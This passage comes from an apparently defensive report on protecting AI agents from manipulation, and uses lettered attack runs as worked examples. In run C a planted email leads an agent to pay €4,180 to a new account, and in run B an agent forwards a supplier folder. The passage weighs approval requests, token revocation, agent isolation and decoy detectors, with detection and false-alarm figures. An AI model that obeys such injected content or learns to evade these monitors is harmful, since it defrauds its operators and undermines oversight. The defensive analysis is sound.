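| Payment | €4,180 to an account ending 7731 | The tool call itself |
| Account paid last time | Ending 2046 | The bank's payment history |
| Account on the invoice | Ending 2046 | The attachment |
| Source of the new number | An email, with the sender's full address | The provenance record |
| Earlier mail from this address | None | The mail server |
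| Can the payment be undone? | Perhaps not | The bank's rules |
| How to check | Northgate's phone number on file | The supplier register |

The request should begin with the most important detail, the mismatch between the accounts. The agent should not write the request, because an agent that believes the email would describe the payment as routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) addresses both this problem and the question of what an approval covers. It proposes binding each approval to a specific effect and having trusted software display the request. For Northgate, the approval would cover one payment of €4,180 to the account ending 7731, and the software would refuse the payment if the agent later changed either detail.

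Even with this request, the employee can't tell whether the email is genuine. If Northgate had changed banks and written from a new address, every line of the request would look much the same. But the request makes it obvious that someone needs to check by phone.

### Revoking the credential

Revoking the agent's bank token is the right response to run D. The thief has only that token, so the next payment order fails, and the company can issue the agent a new one.

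It does much less in run C, where it stops further payments, but the first €4,180 is already gone and the false email is still in the mailbox. An agent with a new token could read the same email next month and pay the same account. The company has to remove the email, and any notes the agent made from it, before restarting the agent.

Revocation also stops all of the agent's legitimate work, so it needs stronger evidence than a hold on one payment. If a day without the agent costs €2,000 and revoking the token would prevent one loss of €4,180, revocation is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above 32%. If the thief could empty an account containing €100,000, that threshold falls to about 2%.

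Stopping one agent disrupts less work than stopping all of them. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security describes isolating and restarting a single agent while the rest keep working, and compares a full shutdown to closing a factory because one machine has a fault. His company sells this service, and the article gives no test results. Phipps also says a misbehaving agent is more often stuck in a loop than taking part in an attack, which is another reason to start by isolating only that agent. The article cites a survey in which nine in ten IT leaders were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much harm an agent had done.

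### Decoys

Unlike the other responses, the company plants decoys before any alarm. Decoys are fake records, passwords and tools that no legitimate task touches, so an agent's use of one is strong evidence in favor of a severe response.

Decoys suit settings where attacks are rare because they can be useful even if they miss most attacks. Suppose a decoy catches 20% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm once in a million legitimate ones. With a million actions a day, ten of them malicious, it produces two real alarms and one false one. That is a precision of 67%, compared with 0.1% for the detector that caught 99% of attacks.

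*AgentShield* raised no false alarms in 485 honest runs, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79%. AgentSpy's 32 clean runs are even weaker evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

*AgentShield* also caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed. On that model, its list of approved recipients and accounts triggered 120 times, and its fake tools only 15. The planted passwords never triggered in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to browse the files that held them. The list is also the part most likely to cause false alarms at a real company, since its accuracy depends on the company's record of whom it deals with.

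Acalvio's *AI Agent Security Risks When Agents Are Manipulated* (2026) argues for using decoys, which the company sells. It reports that every decoy alarm in a US Navy exercise was real, but acknowledges that the exercise did not involve a company's AI agents. It also says that decoys need careful placement and upkeep. For example, if a fake password is in a file that coding assistants routinely read, only an attempt to use the password should raise an alarm.

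A decoy could help with run B. The company could add an invented supplier to the folder and have its mail server search outgoing messages for that name. No legitimate email to an outsider should contain the name, so the server could block any email forwarding the folder.

No decoy would catch run C, where the agent uses only its usual mailbox and bank.
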